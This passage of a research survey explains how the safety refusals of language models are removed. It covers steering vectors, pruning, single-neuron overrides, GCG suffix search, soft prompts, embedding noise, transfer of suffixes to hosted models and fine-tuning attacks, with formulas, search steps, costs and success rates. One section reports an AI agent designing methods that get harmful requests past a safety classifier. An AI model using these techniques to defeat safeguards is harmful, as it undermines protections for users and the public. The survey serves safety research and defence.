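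Korznikov and colleagues added random vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation at that layer. Chance overlap with the refusal direction probably doesn't explain why these vectors sometimes stopped the model from refusing. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Adding a random vector twice as long as the activation would therefore change the activation's component along the refusal direction by only about 3% of its length. It seems more likely that large disturbances sometimes interrupt whatever produces the refusal.

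A random vector that works on one request usually fails on another, so it is a poor attack. But Korznikov and colleagues also averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on the same request about bombs. In the preprint, the average vector was about four times as effective on other requests as a single random one, although it did worse than random on Qwen2.5 32B. An attacker can make such a vector using only a service that lets customers steer a model, without gradients or a copy of the weights. The company Goodfire has offered such a service. The researchers used its public interface to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards "brand identity" at the default settings, and the model complied with requests it would normally refuse.

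Operators of hosted models can also steer activations to strengthen refusals. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a method that pushes the activations of malicious prompts towards refusal and leaves those of harmless prompts largely unchanged.

### Deleting a small share of the weights

Steering can stop a model from refusing by shifting its activations, but it does not identify the weights that produce refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for those weights in Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat.

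Their first method was pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. To choose them, they estimated how much each weight mattered to a given behaviour:

importance = | weight × gradient of the error with respect to that weight |

This approximates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. They scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then kept those that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. (They call single weights "neurons", a word that other researchers use for larger units.)

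The other method works on whole matrices. Any matrix can be written as a sum of pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, and its rank is the smallest number of pieces needed. An edit is low-rank if it changes only a few pieces. Arditi and colleagues' weight edit subtracts one piece from each matrix. In the three-number example, that piece was the column (0.6, 0, 0.8) multiplied by the row (4, 3). Wei and colleagues looked for pieces that mattered to refusals and were at right angles to the pieces that mattered most to ordinary answers.

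About 3% of the weights, or about 100 of 4,096 ranks (2.5%), were specific to refusal. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights from the 7B model raised the attack success rate to close to 100%, with or without a further attack. A low-rank edit did less damage to the model's abilities than removing weights did. In one example, the success rate reached 71% on plain requests and 97% with adversarial suffixes, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed at 0.58.

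These results look cleaner than they are because Wei and colleagues judged success by phrase matching and used a lenient threshold for acceptable accuracy, anything above 0.5. Three of the six tests have two possible answers and the others have four, so guessing scores about 0.38. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would wipe out about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. The low-rank example does not have this problem.

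### A single neuron

Later studies narrowed the target further. A neuron, in the more common sense of the word, is one of the numbers that an MLP computes in its middle step, before it writes its output to the residual stream. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that a 2024 study traced over 90% of safety behaviour to about 5% of these neurons. A 2025 attack called NeuroStrike removed fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers and reached an average success rate of 76.9% on more than 20 open-weight models.

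Kazemi and colleagues, at Apple, then found that overriding one neuron was enough to defeat refusal training. They tested five Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons each. On JailbreakBench, they compared holding the neuron at a fixed value throughout, scaling the change to how strongly the neuron had responded to the prompt, and ordinary directional ablation. The table gives averages over the seven models, with changes in test scores in percentage points.

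| Intervention | Unsafe answers, Llama Guard 3 (%) | Coherent non-refusals, Claude as judge (%) | Change on MMLU | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, fixed value | 91.9 | 91.7 | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| One neuron, scaled to the prompt | 90.1 | 90.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Directional ablation | 91.6 | 93.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The fixed value damaged the models because it applied the same large change to every prompt, as plain steering does. Llama 3.1 70B lost 18.2 points on MMLU. Scaling the change nearly eliminated the damage, because the neuron barely activates on harmless prompts.

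The resemblance to steering is more than superficial. A neuron with the value h adds h × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector stored in the weights. Holding the neuron at the value c therefore changes the MLP's output by:

(c − h) × w

This is steering along w at one layer, with a strength that varies a little between prompts. The values that worked best were much larger than the neuron's usual gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and they pointed the opposite way. So the experiment shows that pushing hard on one neuron can stop refusals, but not that the model normally relies on that neuron to refuse. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) similarly warns that the parts of a model that carry an added steering vector may not be the parts that produce the behaviour naturally.

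Some evidence suggests that these neurons have a natural role. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron's value alone separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as Llama Guard 3 did. In each of the four Qwen3 models with a published base version, the neuron already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests before refusal training. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that refusal training mostly connects an existing signal to refusing, much as Arditi and colleagues suggested.

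Qwen3 14B had at least three neurons that were each sufficient to stop refusals, which makes it fail-open in Coalson and Hong's sense.

### When refusals and abilities overlap

In all these experiments, changing a small part of the model stopped many refusals, and in the best cases it left general ability almost intact. But how well a change removes refusals without harming general ability depends heavily on how carefully the researchers chose the part to change.

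When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusals, without first excluding those that mattered to ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank for refusals cut it to 0.38. The parts of the model that matter most to refusing a request evidently also help it understand requests and write sentences. The overlap was greater in the attention layers than in the MLPs, which may be why single-neuron attacks on MLPs work so well.

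Wei and colleagues also found that weights outside the set they had located could affect refusals. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety, then fine-tuned the 7B model on 50 ordinary instructions. The attack success rate reached 85% even with 67% of all the weights frozen, compared with 91% with none frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that training builds new routes around the frozen weights. A defender therefore can't protect refusal simply by locking the weights where it is located.

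The evidence from newer models is more mixed. Wei and colleagues studied only Llama 2, and Young notes that newer models may spread safety over more of their weights. Training on varied refusal openings, which can weaken ablation, can also spread the refusal signal over more directions, according to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026). Young tested ARA edits of rank 50, compared with one to six for the direction-based edits, and they still left many refusals on Qwen3.8 27B. But someone else's edit removed nearly all of that model's refusals with little loss of ability, so refusal was separable from ability in that model, and the ARA search had failed to find a good edit.

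Yamaguchi and colleagues' edits also damaged reasoning models' performance on harmless reasoning tests, which is the strongest evidence of real overlap. Kazemi and colleagues' single-neuron study doesn't show whether a smaller intervention would avoid that loss, because they ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off.

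## Gradient access: searching for inputs that switch refusal off

Directional ablation, steering and pruning all change the model. Someone who can compute gradients can also leave it unchanged and search for an input that it fails to refuse. If that input is text, the attacker can send it to copies of the model that other people run, whereas an edit affects only the attacker's own copy.

A gradient measures how much each entry in the input vectors affects one number at the model's output, such as the probability that the answer begins a certain way. A single backward pass through the model computes this for every entry at once. Twenty tokens with 4,096 entries each have 81,920 entries in total.

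The bakery's chat model from the section on prefilling starts to give out the recipe 2% of the time. Suppose a small change to the request would raise this to 2.1%. A customer with only a prompt box would need to collect hundreds of thousands of answers to notice the difference. A customer who can see token probabilities needs to run the old and new requests only once each. A customer with gradients can estimate the effect of this change, and of every other small change, before trying any of them.

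### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built the best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens after it, called a suffix. The search tries to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log P( target opening | request + suffix )

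The target opening is a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. The loss is 3.9 when the model gives this phrase a probability of 2%, and 0.7 when the probability is 50%. The loss covers only this phrase because a model that has started to comply usually continues, as the results on prefilling show. Zou and colleagues target a whole phrase because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make it start with "Sure".

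The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at each position in the suffix, and use it to estimate how the loss would change with every possible replacement token.
2. Take a random sample from the most promising replacements.
3. Run the model on each sampled candidate to measure its real loss.
4. Keep the best candidate and start again from it.

A made-up model whose input vectors have only two numbers shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose that the token at some position has the vector (1, 2), the loss is 4, and the gradient at that position is (0.5, −1). The estimated change for a replacement is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two tokens' vectors:

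token A, with the vector (2, 3): 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = −0.5

token B, with the vector (−1, 4): 0.5 × (−2) + (−1) × 2 = −3

token C, with the vector (1, 0): 0.5 × 0 + (−1) × (−2) = +2

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Token B looks best by far by its gradient, but when the attacker runs the model, token B might raise the loss to 4.6 while token A lowers it to 3.4.

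An attacker can change text only in large jumps, from one token to another, which makes the search slow. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single replacements and about 10^90 possible versions. The gradient narrows the choice, but the attacker still has to test many candidates. In the original experiments, each search took about 256,000 runs of the model.

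GCG found a working suffix for 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, and for 56 of 100 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position in the suffix before comparing replacements, worked on 35% of the same 100 requests for Llama 2.

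Other researchers have often found GCG much weaker. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists the success rates that five papers report for it on Llama 2 7B, all on the original paper's benchmark: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. In the tests run for *Sockpuppetting* itself, GCG did about as well as plain requests on Gemma and Llama 3.1, though that version of the search stops early when it stalls. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports GCG success rates of 5% on Llama 3 8B and 77% on a Mistral model, and attributes the difference to Meta's refusal training.

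*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack succeeded less often as model size increased, from Qwen2.5 0.5B through Llama 3.2 1B to gpt-oss-20b. The models come from three developers, so differences in training could explain the trend just as well as size. The paper also found that judging answers by their opening words greatly overstated the attack's success, compared with having GPT-4o read them.

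Low success rates may also mean that the search was poor. *SlotGCG* (2026) inserts the tokens at several places in the prompt instead of only at the end. Combined with I-GCG, an improved version of the search, this method reached 94% on Llama 2 13B. The plain search reached 28% on that model in HarmBench, though with different requests and a different judge.

### Optimising vectors instead of words

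Someone who runs the model locally doesn't have to supply text at all. Local software can skip the step that turns tokens into vectors and feed in any vectors the attacker likes. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few vectors to the request and improve them all at once:

new vector = old vector − step × sign( gradient of the loss )

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1 or −1. In the two-number example, a step of 0.1 moves the vector (1, 2) to (0.9, 2.1). Based on the gradient, this should lower the loss by 0.15, and that prediction is fairly reliable for such a small move. The attacker can then take another step without sampling candidates.

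But no token has the vector (0.9, 2.1), so no text can produce it. A hosted service takes in text and looks up each token's vector in a fixed table, so this attack, often called a soft prompt, needs local access. Methods that treat the choice of tokens as a continuous problem but must end with real tokens have done badly. One of them, GBDA, failed on all 100 requests to Llama 2 7B in Zou and colleagues' tests.

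In Schwinn and colleagues' experiments, the vectors triggered the target opening after nine steps on average, which they estimate is about 10,000 times faster than comparable text searches. With 20 added vectors, Llama 2 7B complied with 68.5% of requests when judged at the first appearance of the target opening, and with all of them when an answer at any point in the optimisation counted.

A single set of vectors also worked across requests. After 90 steps on 130 requests, it succeeded on 93.6% of the rest of the benchmark, compared with 88.8% for a version of the model fine-tuned for 50 steps. Optimizing the vectors took a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did. Schwinn and colleagues judged all these answers by looking for refusal phrases, so the true rates are probably lower.

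Stricter judging does lower them. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, ran several attacks on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with 20 attempts each. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, and the researchers read every one that it marked unsafe. The table gives the percentage of requests that each attack broke on four of their six models. (The other two complied with 97% and 99% of the requests without any attack.)

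| Model | No attack | I-GCG suffix | Soft prompt | Removing refusal directions | Pruning neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 96 | 92 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 93 | 93 |

Soft prompts beat suffixes on all four models, but on Llama 3.1 8B both did far worse than the edits.

Dubey and colleagues' own attack uses no gradients. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the request and tries again with fresh noise until the model complies. This got every model to comply with all 100 requests, usually within a minute each. Llama 3.1 8B took 1.8 attempts on average. Repeated sampling alone can't explain this, since 20 attempts without noise succeeded on only 8% of requests. The noise on that model was about twice as long as the vectors it was added to, so it is strange that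 the model could still follow the request.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a few requests took up to 160 attempts, while the rival attacks made at most 20. The researchers also tuned the strength of the noise to each model and counted partly harmful answers as successes. Some of the requests on which only noise succeeded are hardly dangerous, such as one for a treatment plan for a patient with AIDS. Korznikov and colleagues found much weaker effects, at most 13%, when they added random vectors in later layers, and nobody has explained the difference.

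Attacks on input vectors are now so quick that *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) ranks them mainly by how many requests they break per second. Its method trains a predictor to estimate the gradient, so the attack can skip the backward pass. Training the predictor for one attack on Qwen2.5 3B took about 160 to 260 seconds.

### What one suffix does inside a model

The suffixes that GCG finds usually look like nonsense, and the search doesn't show why they work. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* investigates this for one suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random strings controlled for the effect of adding any text at all.

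At the last token of the prompt, the model's activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when a harmful request appeared alone or with a random string added. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

They then looked at the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and each head divides a fixed amount of attention among those tokens. These heads attended mainly to the harmful request when a random string followed it, but mainly to the suffix when that was used instead, and their output along the refusal direction then fell sharply. Because the total is fixed, attention to the suffix leaves less for the request, so the heads pass on less of what makes it harmful.

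The study covers one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues say that it is not a full explanation. It shows that the shift in attention and the drop occur together, but not that the shift causes the drop. An earlier study they cite found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if models represent harm and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues found. The suffix would then leave the representation of harm mostly intact and block only the step from it to refusal.

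### Searching with token probabilities

An attacker who can see token probabilities can run a cruder search on a hosted model. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, start with a handwritten prompt that wraps the request in a set of rules, and add a suffix. They change a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at random and keep the change if it raises the probability that the answer starts with a chosen word of agreement. They repeat this for up to 10,000 rounds. They then use a suffix that works on an easy request as the starting point for harder ones.

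They tested 50 requests and counted an attack as successful only when GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10. On GPT-4 Turbo, the handwritten prompt alone succeeded on 28% of requests, and adding the search raised this to 96%. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt succeeded on 0%, a prompt written for that model on 72%, and that prompt with the search on 100%. The same approach reached 100% on Llama 3 8B, the model on which *AnchorRep* measured 5% for GCG. So inputs that defeated this model's refusals existed, but GCG rarely found them.

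This attack depends on the token probabilities a provider shows, and hosted models have changed a great deal since. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, but the attacker could usually word the prompt so that the chosen token appeared among them. Noise was a bigger problem, because the same query could return slightly different probabilities each time, which hid small improvements. Earlier attacks had relied on a setting that raises or lowers the odds of chosen tokens, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed it so that it no longer affects the reported probabilities. Anthropic gave no access to token probabilities on its Claude models at the time, which ruled out the search.

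### Moving a suffix from one model to another

An attacker who can't search on the target can search on an open model and try the result on the target, which often worked in 2023. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and a similar open model, then tested them on hosted models with 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2 and 47.9% on the first Claude, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. They suspected that GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Long searches also made suffixes fit the source model too closely, so they worked less well on other models.

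Andriushchenko and colleagues had more success with Claude a year later. They repeatedly sent it their handwritten prompt with a suffix found on GPT-4. This worked on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 3 Opus. Since they sent the prompt and suffix together, the results don't show how much the suffix contributed.

Newer evidence that suffixes transfer between models is much weaker. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a suffix on Vicuna 7B with a better search and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose family supplied Vicuna's training data, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used the same search on more recent models, though for a different problem, in which instructions are hidden in material that an AI agent reads while it works.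 Suffixes optimised on Qwen3 4B also worked on larger Qwen3 models in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Attacks that adapt and agents that improve them

A defence against one kind of search can fail against a slightly different one. Developers trained R2D2, a 7B model, to resist GCG, and the attack succeeded on only 6% of requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues' standard method succeeded on 12%. They reasoned that the training had taught the model to refuse one prompt format, a request followed by a suffix, so they tried a prompt that contained an example of a harmful answer. This succeeded on 90% of requests, and on all of them once they added the random search.

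Such adaptation used to take a skilled person, but AI agents can now do some of it. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published search methods, their scores and a fixed computing budget per attack. The agent wrote a new method, tested it and read the results about 100 times per run. The target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that operators use to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The agent's best method got 80% of 40 harmful requests it had not seen past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. A second, independent run reached 75%. The researchers picked the winning method in each run by its score on the same 40 requests, which slightly inflates the agent's results.

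Another run developed a method using small, unrelated models and the task of making them produce random strings of tokens. The method then made a 70B model follow hidden instructions in all 50 test cases, although the model had been specially trained to resist them. The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%.

Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. The agent did far worse without the library. Even so, the experiments suggest that a defender who tests only against published searches will overestimate a model's resistance. The paper argues that every evaluation of a defence should include a search like the agent's.

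### Searching or editing

Searching for suffixes makes little sense for someone who only wants answers from a downloaded model. I-GCG took Dubey and colleagues about 12 minutes per request on average, and 29 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B. At the average speed, 100 requests would take 20 hours on the graphics processor, and a quarter of them would still fail. Removing the refusal direction takes minutes, and the attacker has to do it only once. A reusable suffix spreads the search time over many requests, but prefilling forces the same kind of opening on the model's response without any search.

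Che and colleagues found a similar ordering on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge. For 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five attacks on the prompt. Versions vulnerable to attacks on the input vectors also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks, which made the input-vector attacks useful for prediction. The researchers could not establish this pattern on nine versions trained to refuse, so a developer can't yet rely on a quick soft-prompt test to predict how well a model will resist suffixes.

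Suffix search matters most when the model runs on somebody else's computer. If a company builds its service on an open-weight model, attackers can download the same weights and compute exact gradients, so they don't have to rely on a suffix transferring from a different model. The company's system prompt or further training may still stop the suffix from working. Attackers can also compute exact gradients for a filter whose weights are published. *Claudini* attacked only the filter, while an attacker would need a single input that passes the filter and also makes the model behind it comply. But the whole search can take place offline, where the operator can't see the failed attempts or close the attacker's account.

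## Fine-tuning refusals away, on one's own hardware or through an API

Fine-tuning removes refusals by the same process that created them. Someone collects requests, pairs each with the answer they want, and trains the model a little further on those pairs. Anyone who has the weights can do this on their own computer or a rented one. Some providers also sell fine-tuning for hosted models, where the customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights.

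Xiangyu Qi, who later led the work on shallow safety alignment, was among the first to measure how little training this takes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning as a search for the change in the weights that minimises:

loss = sum over all examples of −log P( wanted answer | system prompt + request )

GCG minimises much the same quantity, but it holds the weights still and changes the input.

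### Why a few examples can be enough

The bakery's chat model starts to give out its recipe 2% of the time. To simplify, suppose that this choice depends on a single score z inside the model:

P( recipe opening ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For a training example that opens with the recipe, one gradient step changes the score by:

new z = old z + step size × (1 − P)

With a step size of 2, the chance of a recipe opening rises from 2% to 13%, 45%, 71%, 81% and 86% over five steps. The factor 1 − P starts at 0.98 because the model is almost certain to open with an apology. Once it has begun the recipe, the model already has a 95% chance of continuing, so the factor for continuing is only 0.05. Training therefore mostly changes how the response opens, which refusal training had also changed, and hardly affects the model's knowledge of how the recipe continues.

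A real model has billions of weights instead of one score, but refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a harmful example should have its highest loss there. Many refusals also depend on shared signals in the activations, which probably explains why fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can make a model answer thousands of other requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked these signals in Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. The model's activations on harmful prompts aligned less and less with its refusal directions, and the directions themselves moved. The attack success rate rose over the same period, though this alone doesn't prove that these changes caused the rise.

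### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing each original matrix W and training two thin matrices beside it, A and B:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

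Abliteration's edit, W' = W − r(r·W), can also be written as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, with −r as B and the row r·W as A. LoRA can therefore make any single-direction edit to the matrices it covers, as well as many changes that a single-direction edit can't make.

Because the original weights stay frozen, the software can also store them at lower precision. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that a 70B model needs 70 to 80 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight and at least 35 GB at 4 bits. Either amount fits on one high-end graphics processor.

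### The first attacks

Qi's and Lermen's groups both published in October 2023. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, reported fine-tuning attacks on eight open models from five organisations. In November, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reported the same kind of attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. The table gives each group's main results.

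| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 | under $0.20 | harmful answers 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 | five gradient steps | harmful answers 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 50 | not stated | harmful answers 0.3% → 80.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | eight models, 7B and 13B | 100 | one hour on one processor | harmful answers 0–25.5% → 98–99.5% |
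| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | not published | under $200 | refusals 95% → 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (hosted) | 340 | under $245 | harmful answers 6.8% → 94.9% |

The groups counted success differently, so the figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of answers to 330 requests and counted only those that scored 5 out of 5. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, using phrase matching and a human reader, which shows that the model stopped declining but not that its answers were good. Zhan and colleagues had a person label the answers to 59 requests and counted answers that complied while discouraging the user as successes.

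Yang and colleagues gave the best evidence that the effect spreads to topics outside the training data. They left out illegal activity, hate speech and malware, then tested on 200 questions about those topics. On Llama 2 13B, 50 examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 93%, and 100 examples raised it to 99.5%. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make that model safe. The training data were in English, but the tuned model also gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

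The fine-tuned GPT-4 generalised less completely. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder requests, and the model answered ten of them directly. It answered the other six after a few turns of preliminary conversation, while the original GPT-4 still refused.

The fine-tuned models kept almost all of their general ability. Llama 2 70B went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU after Lermen's fine-tuning, and GPT-4 went from 0.820 to 0.813 after Zhan's. Zhan and Yang both took their harmful training answers from weaker models, so an attacker doesn't need to know the answers or have a strong model that will give them. Training on a few poor answers seems to change which requests the model will answer without reducing its knowledge to the level of those answers.

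Most of Zhan's $245 went to people's time, mainly for writing requests. The training cost about $63, which the researchers estimated because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4. Computing costs then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training of Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and of the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50, using standard methods on one processor. Newer methods are three to five times faster. The result is an adapter of less than 100 MB that anyone can add to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to do the training.

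### Do larger or newer models hold out?

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including some that other researchers had hardened. They tried 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack. They kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Harmful fine-tuning reached an average score of 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, which takes less compute. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

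Without the limit on lost accuracy, the configuration that raised Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score the most also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. An attacker who trains too aggressively can end up with a model like this, which complies with everything but is little use for difficult tasks. Gentler settings in the search raised the harmfulness score nearly as much.

In a smaller test on larger models, Hossain and colleagues used LoRA with 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8B version. Larger size gave no protection in this range, but it does make the hardware more expensive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up at least 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, which means renting a group of processors.

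### Harmless data

Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakens refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from under 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest in every case the researchers showed. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) found a much larger effect on GPT-4, whose average harm score rose from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 after training on harmless data.

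Hossain and colleagues also find that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in newer models, but far less than harmful data does. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The 0.35 overstates what an ordinary developer would see, since it comes from the worst of 40 configurations.

Researchers disagree about why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. One explanation is that a few examples in any harmless dataset have gradients that work against refusal, so removing them would solve the problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by ranking examples by their gradients and fine-tuning on the top, the bottom, or a random selection. All of these subsets damaged safety to a similar degree, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The paper proposes that the model still represents harm internally after harmless fine-tuning,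 but that the late MLP layers that turn this information into a refusal are damaged. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a probe can detect harm from the activations of a model that no longer refuses.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why harmless training drifts towards refusals. It is tempting to think that a model has so many weights that training on, say, customer emails will almost never move it in a direction that matters for safety. The paper argues that this can be true at the first step and then stop being true, because the loss surface is curved and bends the path of training. A simplified version treats the bend as a constant acceleration a towards the sensitive direction, starting from rest. After training for a time t:

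distance moved ≈ ½ × a × t²

Near its minimum, a loss grows with the square of the distance from that minimum, so with c for the sharpness of the curve:

damage to safety ≈ ½ × c × distance² = ⅛ × c × a² × t⁴

Under certain geometric conditions, and while the damage is small, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. A short test run could therefore look safe, and a run four times as long could be 256 times worse. Qi and colleagues, however, found that more passes over the Alpaca dataset did not reliably make their models more harmful, perhaps because the models had begun to overfit and gave worse answers of every kind.

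### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

In 2023, customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service controlled only the training examples and the number of passes over them. A provider can scan the examples before training, test the model afterwards, and monitor how customers use it, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data was weak at first and let through all 100 of the harmful examples used by Qi and colleagues. When they ran the examples through three moderation tools, the tools flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4 gave every example the maximum harm score, so a far better filter was already possible. By December 2023, according to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, OpenAI was blocking the harmful datasets in Qi's study from being used to fine-tune GPT-4. Later work found ways past such screening,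 and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that every fine-tunable frontier model it tested was vulnerable.

Providers can also add refusal examples to the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusal examples and 1.8% before fine-tuning.

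Microsoft describes two automatic checks on its Azure service. A training job fails if the data contain harmful material above a set severity, and the customer gets a list of the categories. After training, Azure tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Screening can also obstruct honest customers. In a question on Microsoft's forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that the data check had rejected examples essential for training a classifier, 70 of them for violence, although the organisation already had approval to change its content filters.

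OpenAI runs safety tests on tuned models too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed these tests, even though the same data had passed earlier. Harmless data can erode refusals, so such a failure may be correct, but a reply in the thread announced a fix on OpenAI's side.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Eight days later it will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions. In May 2026, a customer wrote in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 variants still accepted training on example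 answers.

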